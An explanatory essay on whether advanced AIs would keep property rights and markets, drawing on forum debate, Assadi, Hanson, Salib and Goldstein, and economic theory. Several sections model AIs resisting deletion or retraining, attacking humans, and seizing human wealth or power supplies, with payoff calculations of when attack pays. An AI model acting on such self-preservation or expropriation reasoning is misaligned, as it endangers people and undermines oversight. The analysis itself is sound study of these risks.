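# Would advanced AIs adopt property rights and markets, or coordinate in some better way?

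## What the question is, and the concepts it needs

People who want different things mostly divide up resources through property and trade. Each owns some, and whoever wants more has to offer something in exchange. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether advanced AIs would do the same if many of them came to act for goals of their own. A short 2025 exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum where people argue about AI risk, contains much of the dispute. It took place under *The Problem*, an introduction to the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect smarter-than-human AI to end in human extinction unless governments step in. One commenter objected that capitalism and property rights had lasted 5,000 years, through almost every change of technology and a growth in population of about five orders of magnitude, so AIs would probably just carry on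 with ordinary business. Another replied that AIs ganging up on humans also looked like a fairly natural outcome, and that such alliances can form when one system gives way to another, as under colonialism or in the industrial revolution. This second commenter thought the rise of AI could well be such a time, unless human property and capitalism are the best method of coordination that AIs could devise.

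The claim about the 5,000 years is somewhat overstated. Growth of five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000, which would put the population of the ancient world at about 80,000 people, far too few. A more serious problem is that property is much older than capitalism on any strict definition of capitalism, so the long survival of property doesn't show that capitalism has lasted as long. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property*, private property in land goes back at least ten millennia, and people in the Stone Age already owned tools and clothes.

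### Property, markets, capitalism and planning

A property right is a recognised claim to use a thing, to keep others from it and to transfer it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), Jennifer owns a steel factory and wants to close it. If her workers occupy the building, she can call the police rather than fight them for it, because the police recognise her claim. AIs with no police above them would have to get that recognition from one another. Expropriation is taking an owner's property without consent or compensation.

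A person can hold some parts of a property right without the others. A tenant may use a house but not sell it, and in countries with a "right to roam" a landowner cannot keep walkers out. Many lawyers therefore describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights. AIs might adopt only some of these rights. For example, they could trade hours on a shared computer that no single AI owns.

Private property is also only one way of settling who uses what. Under common property, everyone may use the resource, as with a park. Under collective property, the community decides how to use it, as with a military base. Every modern society mixes these with private ownership. Any society that wants to avoid conflict needs rules of some kind, but they don't have to be rules of private property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point in response to the argument, sometimes offered, that the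 need for rules justifies private property. It notes that some societies lived for millennia without private property in land or in the other main resources of their economies. The first LessWrong commenter argued that any world will converge on property because theft and violence waste so much. That waste does give AIs a reason to want rules, but the rules could assign resources by committee decision or timetable instead of ownership.

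A market is an arrangement in which owners exchange things at prices they agree to. Capitalism is an economy in which private owners hold most of the means of production (land, factories, machines) and markets allocate them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that firms produce for profit and that people own their labour power and are free to sell it or withhold it. AIs don't meet that last condition today, because companies own them and no AI sells its own labour. Talk of AIs "adopting" property therefore usually means that they would become owners instead of being owned.

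Central planning means that one decision-maker allocates resources by instruction, instead of leaving owners to trade them. For example, a ministry might tell each steel mill how much to send where.

Property can exist without capitalism. Guive Assadi notes in *The case for AI property rights* that even the Soviet Union accepted limited property rights after its first years, letting households own their furniture while the state held the factories. Markets have also worked inside very different legal systems. Roman merchants traded under a law that let them own people, and Chinese firms trade today alongside a large state sector. Whether AIs would have markets is therefore a separate question from whether they would have capitalism.

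### Coordination problems

In a coordination problem, each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, and all of them do better if their choices fit together. The philosopher David Lewis used such problems in 1969 to explain what a convention is. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out his central game, in which two players each pick one of two options and get a payoff of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. With drivers for players it looks like this, the row driver's payoff first:

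| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **One driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **One driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both toss a coin, they match half the time and expect a payoff of ½ each. The chance of matching falls quickly with more drivers, and ten who toss coins all choose the same side only once in 512 tries. A convention gives each driver the full 1, and nothing about roads determines which side it must pick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers tend to agree that conventions are "up to us", in the sense that neither human nature nor the rest of the world fixes them.

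Property partly resembles this game. Two AIs that both want a stretch of desert for solar panels do better with any agreed boundary than by continuing to fight. But unlike the drivers, each prefers the boundary that gives it more land, so their interests only partly align. The theory of such games provides most of the terms needed for this debate.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

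An outcome is *efficient* if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Suppose each driver's payoff were 2 if everyone kept left and still 1 if everyone kept right. Both would remain equilibria, since a lone driver who switched sides would crash and get 0, but only keeping left would be efficient. A population that started on the right could stay there indefinitely. To reach the better outcome, the drivers would have to switch together, as Swedish drivers did in 1967, when the government set a single day for the change from left to right.

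A *focal point* is an equilibrium that agents choose from several because each expects the others to choose it. A comment under the forum post *Property as Coordination Minimization* retells an example from David Friedman, an economist who used the idea to explain property. Two people bargain over how to split a dollar. A player who insists on 70 cents might be bluffing and might accept 60. Insisting on 50 is more believable, because the even split is unlike any other and a player who gives it up doesn't know where the bargaining will end.

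*Transaction costs* are the time, effort and money spent on finding partners, bargaining, and writing and enforcing agreements. They can grow with the number of people involved, so thirty friends may never agree on a restaurant, even though three could do it in a minute.

*Private information* is what one agent knows and others cannot check, such as a seller's knowledge of how often a used machine has broken down. A well-chosen *mechanism* can solve some of the problems this causes. A mechanism is a set of rules, such as a sealed-bid auction, that turns agents' messages into an allocation and payments.

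*Commitment* means a promise that its maker cannot later break, or would not find worth breaking. A strong AI might offer a weak one a fair payment to disarm, but could take the payment back once the weak one has disarmed. If the weak one foresees this, it refuses, and both lose a deal they wanted.

Assadi stresses that bargaining theorists treat private information and the inability to commit to a deal as the main obstacles to agreement between *fully rational* parties. Greater intelligence would therefore remove these obstacles only if it gave the parties new ways to prove what they know and to bind themselves to a deal. Whether AIs would have such ways is one of the main points in dispute.

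### Four claims that are easy to run together

Daniel Filan, interviewing Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast episode, summed up his guest's view by calling property a "stable coordination mechanism" that has been incredibly useful throughout human history. Those are already two claims, and the wider debate contains four:

- *Stability*: AIs that had property rights among themselves would keep them, because none would gain by breaking them alone.
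- *Efficiency*: property and markets come close to the best arrangement available, so that few changes remain that would help some AIs and hurt none.
- *Adoption*: AIs that were free to choose would take up property, or reinvent it if it had gone.
- *Coverage*: the rights that AIs respected would include the rights of humans.

A stable rule can be inefficient. *Property as Coordination Minimization* gives an example from Berkeley, California, a city with a housing shortage. An owner there who wants to replace a house with a larger one needs permission from the city, which must first hear comments from the neighbours. A retiree who would lose a view comes to comment, but the people who would one day rent the extra floors generally do not. Perhaps those tenants would pay the retiree for the view, but nobody can bring the two sides together to make the deal, so the rule remains and the larger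 house isn't built.

Property rights can be efficient without being stable. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned the peasants' crops and abolished private trade. In Assadi's account, the economy collapsed and Lenin then retreated from these policies. War had already wrecked much of the economy, so the episode is poor evidence of how much harm the loss of property did. But it does show that a group with enough power can abolish property rights even when doing so makes nearly everyone poorer, perhaps including the group itself.

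Whether AIs would adopt a system is a separate question from whether it would serve them well or last. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and communicates. Because the model has learned from text full of contracts and invoices, such agents might set up a market out of habit where a shared timetable would serve them better. Assadi expects AIs to enter the human economy gradually and end up "stuck with" the property system they find there. If he is right, property could be quite stable even among AIs that would never have chosen it from scratch.

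Coverage is the claim that matters most to human readers, and it gets the least support from the other three. Before 1865, courts in the American South protected free citizens' property with some care while treating enslaved people as part of that property. Humans could also be safe without any property rights among AIs, as is roughly the case today, when people own things and AI systems own nothing. Even owning things isn't necessary for protection, since dogs own nothing and many countries have laws against cruelty to them.

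Once these claims are separated, the condition after "unless" in the LessWrong reply looks both too demanding and too lenient. Property could last among AIs without being the best method they could devise, just as a country can keep driving on one side of the road even if the other would be better. And even if property were the best method for AIs, that would not by itself give humans a place in it.

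### What the answers depend on

Much of the disagreement comes from four assumptions that writers often leave unstated.

The answer depends partly on how many AIs there will be, because a single AI that controls everything has nobody to trade with and nobody to fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is hard to predict whether one AI or several will end up dominant, as they write in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They count copies that all work toward the same end as one AI, so they are counting competing goals rather than running programs. Assadi agrees that a single winner would have no coordination problem, and so no need to respect anyone's property for the sake of coordination, but he disagrees with them about how likely a single winner is.

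Advanced AIs' goals could be alike in two senses. Two AIs might want the same outcome, such as a world with more paperclips, and then they have no reason to dispute who owns the wire used to make them. But if each wants to own the most paperclips, they will fight over the wire, even though their goals can be described in the same words. Property rights are useful only in the second case, or when the AIs' goals simply differ.

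Whether AIs would agree on property boundaries and keep to them depends partly on how equal their power is. If each of two AIs can wreck the other's machines, both have a reason to settle on a boundary. If one can take what it likes without harm to itself, the boundary needs support from third parties who would punish the taker or stop dealing with it. Power can also shift after the agreement, and then the AIs face the problem of commitment again.

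Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds and check for honesty. Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. The better AIs can read one another, the less private information they have and the more easily they can make binding promises, so property might be much less useful to them.

The main positions differ in what they expect to coordinate AIs. Assadi expects AIs to keep property rights, including those of humans, because violating them would endanger each AI. The economist Robin Hanson had made a related recommendation in 2009, that people should strive for a law that they and robots both accept, and worry less about whether the robots have the right values. Another view is that prices make use of knowledge scattered among many agents more efficiently than any planner could. Its opponents expect a single plan, or a few enormous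 AI firms, to take over what markets do now. Others expect two AIs to merge themselves or their goals into one agent that pursues an agreed compromise, or to make promises that are made binding by code both sides can inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if AIs do respect property, they will respect one another's and not ours. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on wealth after advanced AI, raises the possibility that AI will change so much that normal property relations lose all meaning.

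## The view that AIs will keep property because breaking it endangers each of them

Robin Hanson put forward an early version of this view in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to a recent workshop where two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, which he thought was the wrong thing to worry about. If you had to move to another country, you would look for a place where people would pay for your skills, the things you like were cheap, and you didn't have to fear for your life or belongings. You probably wouldn't check how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values.

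Hanson thinks we should judge robots in the same way. Until they are vastly more capable than us, we should want them to be able and law-abiding, since able robots make better trading partners. After that, we will be more like someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their savings. If the robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects our "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world, whatever the robots want.

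In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later post about a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson gave a reason for much stronger robots to keep one law for everybody, instead of one for themselves and another for us. He argued that our descendants should hesitate to break deeply entrenched contract law, because breaking it once might lead it to unravel further and endanger the larger institutions that rest on it. He therefore recommended strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, through which older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. Chalmers's ideal was AI systems that provably have benign values and provably pass them on to any systems they create. Hanson considered contracts far easier to bring about, though he accepted that they might fail in some scenarios.

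### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a lawyer and a philosopher, make a more formal argument by modeling a conflict between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Under present law, companies may delete or retrain their AI systems at will. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have a replacement that shares 80%. The AI has a reason to resist because it can't pursue its goals after deletion. If it resisted, the police and the courts would take the company's side.

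Each player can attack or ignore the other. An attack here means an attempt to disempower the other side for good, because anything less would invite a counterattack. The AIs' payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So whatever the AIs do, humans do better by attacking, and the same is true of the AIs. Both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

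The result depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein chose them by assuming that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of what could be won, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that two attacks destroy more than one. They acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and they picked the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. The table is therefore a worst case to design for, and is not in itself evidence that humans and AIs would fight.

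A treaty against attacking wouldn't help, because a breach would leave the victim no court to sue in. A legal right not to be deleted also does too little in their view. It benefits AIs only by taking from humans, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it once it became expensive. Ordinary contracts are more promising because both sides gain from them. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size.

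In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack ends the game, whereas trading can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is true only of quite patient players. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI that discounts the future by more than about 20% a year should attack. With one trade a week, the limit falls to about 3%. Frequent trade therefore matters a great deal, and Salib and Goldstein do expect billions of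 contracts.

Peace also depends on trust, because trade does not remove the bad equilibrium. An AI that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. After 1,667 trades, peace beats attacking by only one point if humans stay peaceful, so by the table's numbers a chance of about one in a thousand that humans will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. If the AI expects to earn 10,000 from trade, it should keep trading unless it puts the chance of a human attack above five in six. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant contract, property and tort rights (rights to sue for harm) early, before AIs become dangerous. Humans could exploit weak AIs instead, so granting them rights would mean giving something up, which would make it a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

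All this requires humans to have something that AIs want to buy. We could sell our land and machines, but only once. After that, the AIs would have to want our labour, and Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if they do every job better than we do. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires Betty, who charges $300, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers, since people don't need chips to live. But an AI that is short of energy would have no use for workers who also need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do best to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

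If both sides knew when human labour would lose its value, conflict could start well before then. Once fewer than 1,667 trades remained, the AIs would gain more from attacking than from finishing the series, and humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. The paper's model avoids this problem by assuming that nobody knows in advance how many trades there will be. The model also treats all AIs as one player, so it doesn't show how AIs would treat one another's property.

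### The fear of being next

Assadi, in a post last edited in January 2026, argues from what AIs have to fear from one another. He does not assume that humans have anything to sell, since we might live entirely off what we own. If some AIs seized our property, every other owner would see that ownership can fail, and none could be sure of being safe. Even owners who were never robbed would find less to buy, because others work and invest less when they might lose the results.

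Each AI therefore has a reason to oppose the seizure of others' property. In Assadi's terms, secure property is a focal point, and the AIs' support for it does not depend on affection for humans, shared values, a balance of military power or even trade with the owners.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. They would gain about $3,000 per American. Assadi grants that sympathy for Alaskans is part of why nobody proposes this, but he thinks the biggest reason is that taking everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property everywhere else.

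The example doesn't show which of these reasons applies. As Filan pointed out on AXRP, Alaskans own a lot of guns and would inflict losses on anyone who tried to conquer them, and ordinary Americans are in much the same position as ordinary Alaskans. A powerful AI would not be in the same position as a human. Assadi described the case as a hypothetical and didn't claim it as evidence.

He cites the Bolshevik expropriations of 1918 to 1921, a policy called War Communism, as evidence. He said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population.

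Economic historians agree that the economy collapsed, but they are less ready to blame the loss of property. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed Russia's national income from 1913 to 1928. They found that the economy did somewhat better in the First World War than scholars had thought, and worse in the civil war. This helps Assadi's case because it places more of the damage in the years when the Bolsheviks were abolishing private ownership. However, Markevich and Harrison attribute the damage to the two wars. They also found that the mixed economy of the 1920s, which brought back some private trade, never fully made up the losses. Perhaps owners who had lost everything once were slow to invest again, as Assadi would predict, but damaged railways and the deaths of workers would also have slowed the recovery.

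Assadi also denies that respect for property is a human instinct that AIs might lack. Hunter-gatherers, he notes, mostly force good hunters to share. They ridicule and shun a man who keeps his kill, and in the end they may murder him. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this "socially enforced altruism". If people acquired strong property rights only later, because large economies needed them, AIs could acquire them for the same reason. But the example counts somewhat against him. Hunter-gatherers settled on compulsory sharing because hunting luck was so uneven that sharing served them better than ownership would have. AIs in unfamiliar circumstances might also find that some other rule suits them better than property.

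War Communism also differs from Assadi's scenario in whom it expropriated, and this would matter even if the loss of property rights explained the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks took land from people who farmed it and factories from people who ran them. AIs that expropriated human rentiers would be taking from people who produced nothing, so the AIs would lose no output if those people lost their incentive to work.

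### Whether AIs could draw the line at usefulness

Filan argued on AXRP in February 2026 that property rights are valuable because they let agents do useful things without interference. AIs could therefore agree to respect the property of everyone who contributes and exclude everyone who doesn't, and an AI with a job would have little to fear from that rule.

Assadi described three types of AI, A, B and C, with A the weakest and C the strongest. All three do useful work. Progress will eventually make A as useless as humans are, though it will still own its savings. If the AIs have already established that the useless can be liquidated, A will be next. Assadi compared this to the old maxim that he who does not work shall not eat, under which no one could safely retire.

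This gives the A type a reason to object to robbing humans, but the C type may be strong enough to ignore the objection. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might strike, or at least demand higher wages. Filan said that if the strongest AIs made up 60% of the workforce and the weaker ones 40%, the strongest could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to blow up their own data centre. He added that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple jobs, so the conquerors would soon have to build new small models. Filan thought it was an open question whether computers will stay easy to destroy once they are valuable enough to protect properly.

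AIs might also escape obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi raised this possibility himself and asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to improve. Their makers can log the training data, inspect every artificial neuron, and design new AIs with later improvements in mind, whereas human brains did not evolve to be upgraded. Assadi suggested that a digital emulation of a human would share some of these advantages. Even if he is right, upgrades would protect humans by making them useful again, but his argument was meant to protect humans who produce nothing.

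A deeper problem with upgrades is that an AI might not mind being replaced, depending on what it wants. People who fear poverty in old age fear it for themselves. But an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world could hand its factories to a better paperclip maker and lose nothing by retiring. It would have to trust that its successor had the same goal, and the other AIs would have to respect the transfer. If both conditions held, the prospect of becoming obsolete would give it no reason to protect humans.

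### How much risk a seizure would be worth

A simple calculation helps to show what the fear of being next would have to achieve. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that *n* equally strong AIs own all the world's wealth except for a share *h*, which belongs to humans. Each AI owns (1 − *h*)/*n*. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each will own 1/*n*. But the seizure also weakens property, and so adds a risk *q* that any given AI will later lose everything. An AI that simply wants as much wealth as possible on average gains from the seizure only if

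(1 − *q*) × 1/*n* > (1 − *h*)/*n*, which simplifies to *q* < *h*.

An AI breaks even on average when its risk of losing everything after the seizure equals the human share of wealth, however many AIs there are. Suppose there are 100 units of wealth, with humans owning 5 and 10 AIs owning equal shares of the rest. Each AI has 9.5 units before the seizure and 10 after it. A 5% risk of losing everything reduces the average back to 9.5, so the AIs gain nothing. If humans owned half of everything, the AIs would gain on average at any risk below 50%.

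The smaller the human share of wealth, the smaller the risk needed to deter AIs from taking it. If humans owned a thousandth of the world's wealth, the AIs would be deterred by an added risk of just over one in a thousand of losing their own. This fits Hanson's picture of retired humans living comfortably on a sum that is small to the robots.

At the other extreme, if humans own everything, the AIs have nothing to lose and any chance of success is worth taking. Assadi therefore wants the law to let AIs earn wages and own property, which would deliberately lower *h*. On AXRP he limited this proposal to AIs whose goals persist across situations, which he thinks rules out current ones. The same reasoning implies that fear of being next protects us least in the early years, when AIs are strong enough to take things but humans still own most property. Our safety would then have to come from something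 else, such as the AIs' goals or their limited power.

The formula leaves out the damage a seizure would do. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources. If the AIs lost that much by seizing human property, they would end up worse off whenever the human share was below 20%, even with no risk of being next. But our presence may harm AIs by more than our property is worth. A reader commenting on Hanson's post suggests that AIs might want to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. If humans owned a thousandth of everything and getting rid of us also made the AIs' world 2% more productive, the AIs could accept a risk of about 2.1%, some twenty times the break-even risk without that gain.

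If only half of the AIs took our 5% and shared it among themselves, each would gain twice as much and could accept a risk of about 9.5%. But the other half would gain nothing, and would have seen that the first half was willing to seize property.

The largest uncertainty is whether *q* would shrink along with *h*. Taking half the world's wealth from its owners would alarm every other owner, but taking a thousandth from humans, who are quite unlike any AI, might alarm hardly anyone, and *q* could then fall below a thousandth too. A small human share is safe only if AIs see its seizure as a sign of how they might one day be treated, and Filan objects that they might not see it that way.

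### What the argument needs

The view depends on there being several AIs with competing goals. Assadi thinks a single winner could come from a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. Following a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, he asks how many times the efficiency of software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Improvement accelerates if the answer is above one and fizzles out if it is below. He thinks the figure for recent AI is about as likely to be above one as below it. But recent progress also drew on growing supplies of chips and data. Without that growth, he puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%, a personal estimate from data he calls extremely noisy. From his reading of colonial history, he also expects expropriation mainly where a powerful society of AIs meets ours suddenly.

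The view also requires that AIs keep becoming obsolete, or at least expect to. On AXRP, Filan found continued progress plausible but wondered whether technology might one day reach a physical limit, after which the best AIs would stay the best. Assadi answered that economies change even without new science. He gave the example of Silly Bandz, animal-shaped rubber bracelets that were once a craze. The AIs that are best at making one fad may not be best at making the next. He also speculated that some AIs might want to work for a while and then retire on their savings, though he did not want his argument to depend on this.

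Lastly, the view requires that AIs have no far better way to coordinate than watching how others behave. Assadi expects AIs to be better at coordinating than we are, and considers several methods that might help, including AIs built jointly to enforce treaties. But he thinks that as long as AIs predict one another's conduct from past behavior, a seizure of human property will make the AIs that took part look dangerous to the rest. If each AI could instead prove to the others that it would rob only humans, the others would learn nothing new about their own safety from the seizure. In the calculation above, *q* would then be close to zero, and even a very small human share would be worth taking.

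## The view that prices are the cheapest way to use scattered knowledge

AIs might keep property for fear of being robbed, even if it served them poorly. Another argument for markets is that any large group of agents, human or not, needs a way to use knowledge scattered among its members. Prices let agents act on what others know without anyone having to share that knowledge. If this is right, AIs that abolished markets would have to reinvent prices or accept waste.

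### The socialist calculation debate

The argument grew out of a dispute about socialism that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Under socialism the state would own all the factories and machines, so nobody would buy or sell them. According to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), Mises thought that capital goods would therefore have no genuine market prices and that a central planner could not allocate them efficiently. Suppose a planner can get the same electricity from a dam, which takes a lot of concrete, or from a power station, which takes a lot of coal. Without prices for concrete and coal, the planner can't tell whether the dam or the power station is cheaper.

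In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's scheme, the board would raise the price of any good that ran short and lower the price of any good that piled up. By then both sides accepted that an economy needs prices but disagreed about whether it needs private owners.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the planners had misunderstood the problem. Nobody knows all the resources, techniques and wants in an economy, so nobody can work out the best plan by logic alone. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", for example that a steamer is about to sail half empty or that a machine is standing idle. He thought such knowledge could not reach a central board as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality.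 Circumstances also change from day to day, so people on the spot have to make the decisions, but they also need to know how their choices affect everyone else.

Prices let people respond to scarcity without knowing its cause. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has failed or because somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises in either case, and users of tin economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the adjustment spreads through the whole economy although hardly anyone knows what started it.

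Hayek also argued that a single mind with all the data would need something like prices. It would have to give each scarce resource a number showing its importance to the whole plan, or else recalculate the entire plan after every small change. An AI that controlled everything would probably keep such numbers too, but it would not need owners or trade.

He wrote that people had stumbled upon prices, and that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain valued features of the existing system, such as people's freedom to choose their work and so use what they know. He did not claim that markets were the best possible system. He was judging human designers up to 1945, and AIs may be better at designing alternatives.

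Prices also leave out some of what informed traders know. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) explains that they must, because gathering information costs money and nobody could earn that money back if prices already reflected everything. AIs that used computing time for research would also need a return on it.

### When market prices give an efficient outcome

The first welfare theorem is the standard result in favour of markets. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every agent buys the best bundle of goods it can afford, every firm chooses its most profitable output, and supply matches demand for every good. Under the theorem, any such equilibrium is efficient if no agent is large enough to move prices, buyers and sellers know what they are trading, and each agent would always like a little more of something. The theorem also requires that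 everything agents care about has an owner and a market, so that nobody suffers from, say, a neighbour's smoke without compensation.

To prove this, suppose some other allocation helped one agent and hurt nobody. That agent could not have afforded its new bundle, or it would already have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought it and used the leftover money to make themselves better off. So the new bundles together cost more than the old ones. But firms already earn as much as they can at these prices, so they could not produce goods worth the larger total.

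The theorem doesn't depend on the agents being human, but AIs might break its assumptions. A few enormous AIs would certainly move prices. The theorem also fits AIs that care only about what they own or use. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist, no matter who owned them, would care what every other agent did with its own wire. Other agents' use of their property would then affect this AI as smoke affects a neighbour, and the theorem would not apply.

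In *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, Jordan (1982) studied traders who each know only their own goods and preferences. He proved that competitive trade uses fewer variables in its messages than any other procedure that always reaches an efficient allocation, never leaves a trader worse off than if it had kept what it brought, and meets some technical conditions such as continuity.

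With *K* traders and *L* goods, that smallest number is *K*(*L* − 1). For 100 traders and 10 goods it is 900, made up of nine relative prices and the amounts of nine goods that each of 99 traders buys or sells. The remaining amounts can be calculated from these, because each trader's purchases must equal its sales in value and the total bought of each good must equal the total sold.

The saving in communication can be small, though. Jordan also considered a procedure that maximises a particular sum of the traders' utilities while leaving nobody worse off than before. It needs at least *KL* numbers, or 1,000 in this example. AIs with fast connections could send another hundred numbers if they preferred its outcome.

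A more important limitation is that Jordan's proof assumes something close to property from the start, because it requires that no trader end up worse off than with its original goods. He shows that without this condition, other efficient procedures need no more numbers than competitive trade. One of these treats all traders as if they gave the first good twice its true weight, then lets them trade competitively on that basis. The result is still efficient, but a trader may end up worse off than if it had kept its own goods. So the theorem can't show that AIs without property would have a reason to adopt it.

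Jordan's traders exchange goods but don't produce any. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the minimum-message result to economies with production, as long as there are no increasing returns, meaning that producing more never makes production more efficient.

### Why any efficient procedure reveals prices

Suppose two factories need steel and only four tonnes are available. The table shows how much each additional tonne is worth to each factory, and only that factory knows its own values.

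| | First tonne | Second tonne | Third tonne | Fourth tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tractor factory** | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| **Bridge factory** | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The best plan gives each factory two tonnes, for a total value of 18 + 15 = 33. Moving a tonne from bridges to tractors would lose 6 and gain 5, while moving one the other way would lose 8 and gain 4. A market price of 5.5 would produce the same plan, since each factory would buy two tonnes.

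Now suppose a planner distributes the steel by order, without mentioning prices, but may ask the factories any questions it likes. To be sure of its plan, it must know that the tractor factory's third tonne is worth no more than the bridge factory's second. Suppose the answers so far show only that the tractor factory's third tonne is worth at most 5.7 and the bridge factory's second at least 5.3. Each factory answered from its own figures alone, so those extremes could both be true, and moving a tonne from the bridge factory to the tractor factory would then gain 0.4.

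The planner therefore has to keep asking until the upper limit for the tractor factory is no higher than the lower limit for the bridge factory. Any number between the two limits is then a price at which the tractor factory wouldn't buy a third tonne and the bridge factory wouldn't sell its second, so the planner has found a price without looking for one. Ruling out a move of one tonne in the other direction, from the tractor factory to the bridge factory, reveals a price in the same way. Here a single price can rule out both moves, because each further tonne is worth less than the one before.

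Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved this for any number of agents and any set of possible allocations. They assume that agents can compensate one another with money, so an efficient allocation is one with the greatest total value. Any procedure guaranteed to find such an allocation must also reveal prices that support it, though these may differ between agents and between units. Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, extended the result to many goals besides efficiency. For a large class of them, the way to check an outcome that reveals the least information is to offer each agent a set of options and confirm that it prefers none of them to the outcome.

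However intelligent AIs become, then, they can't find an efficient plan from scattered private values without also finding prices, but they could find those prices without markets. A planner that asked both factories for all eight figures could work out the price of steel and then distribute the steel by order, with no money changing hands. Nisan and Segal's result is therefore as compatible with Lange's case for socialist planning as with Mises's case for markets.

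Agents that can accept slightly less than the best plan may not need to reveal prices. Groves and Hart, in *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, studied a large team of firms that share one stock of resources. Each firm works out a single demand from its local information. The allocator gives firms exactly what they ask for until the stock runs out, and the rest get nothing. If the demands are suitably calculated, output per firm approaches the best possible level as the number of firms grows. This could work for AIs with a common goal, but AIs with different goals would have a reason to inflate their demands.

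### False reports, bundles and minimum amounts

Jordan, Nisan and Segal all begin by assuming that agents answer honestly. If the steel were free, the bridge factory could claim that all three tonnes were worth 9 each. It would then get three tonnes and raise its own value from 15 to 19, but the total for both buyers would fall from 33 to 29. At a price of 5.5, it has no reason to make that claim, because the third tonne costs more than the 4 it is worth. But with only two buyers, the bridge factory can gain by understating what steel is worth to it. If it says that its second tonne is worth only 5.1, it still gets two tonnes, and the price can't be higher than 5.1.

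Nisan and Segal describe payments that make it best for each factory to report its needs honestly. Each factory pays for the loss its presence causes the other. Without the bridge factory, the tractor factory would use all four tonnes and get 25. With it, the tractor factory gets 18, so the bridge factory pays 7 and keeps a net gain of 8. If the bridge factory exaggerated its needs to get three tonnes, it would pay 15 and keep only 4. If it understated them and got one tonne, it would pay 2 and keep 7.

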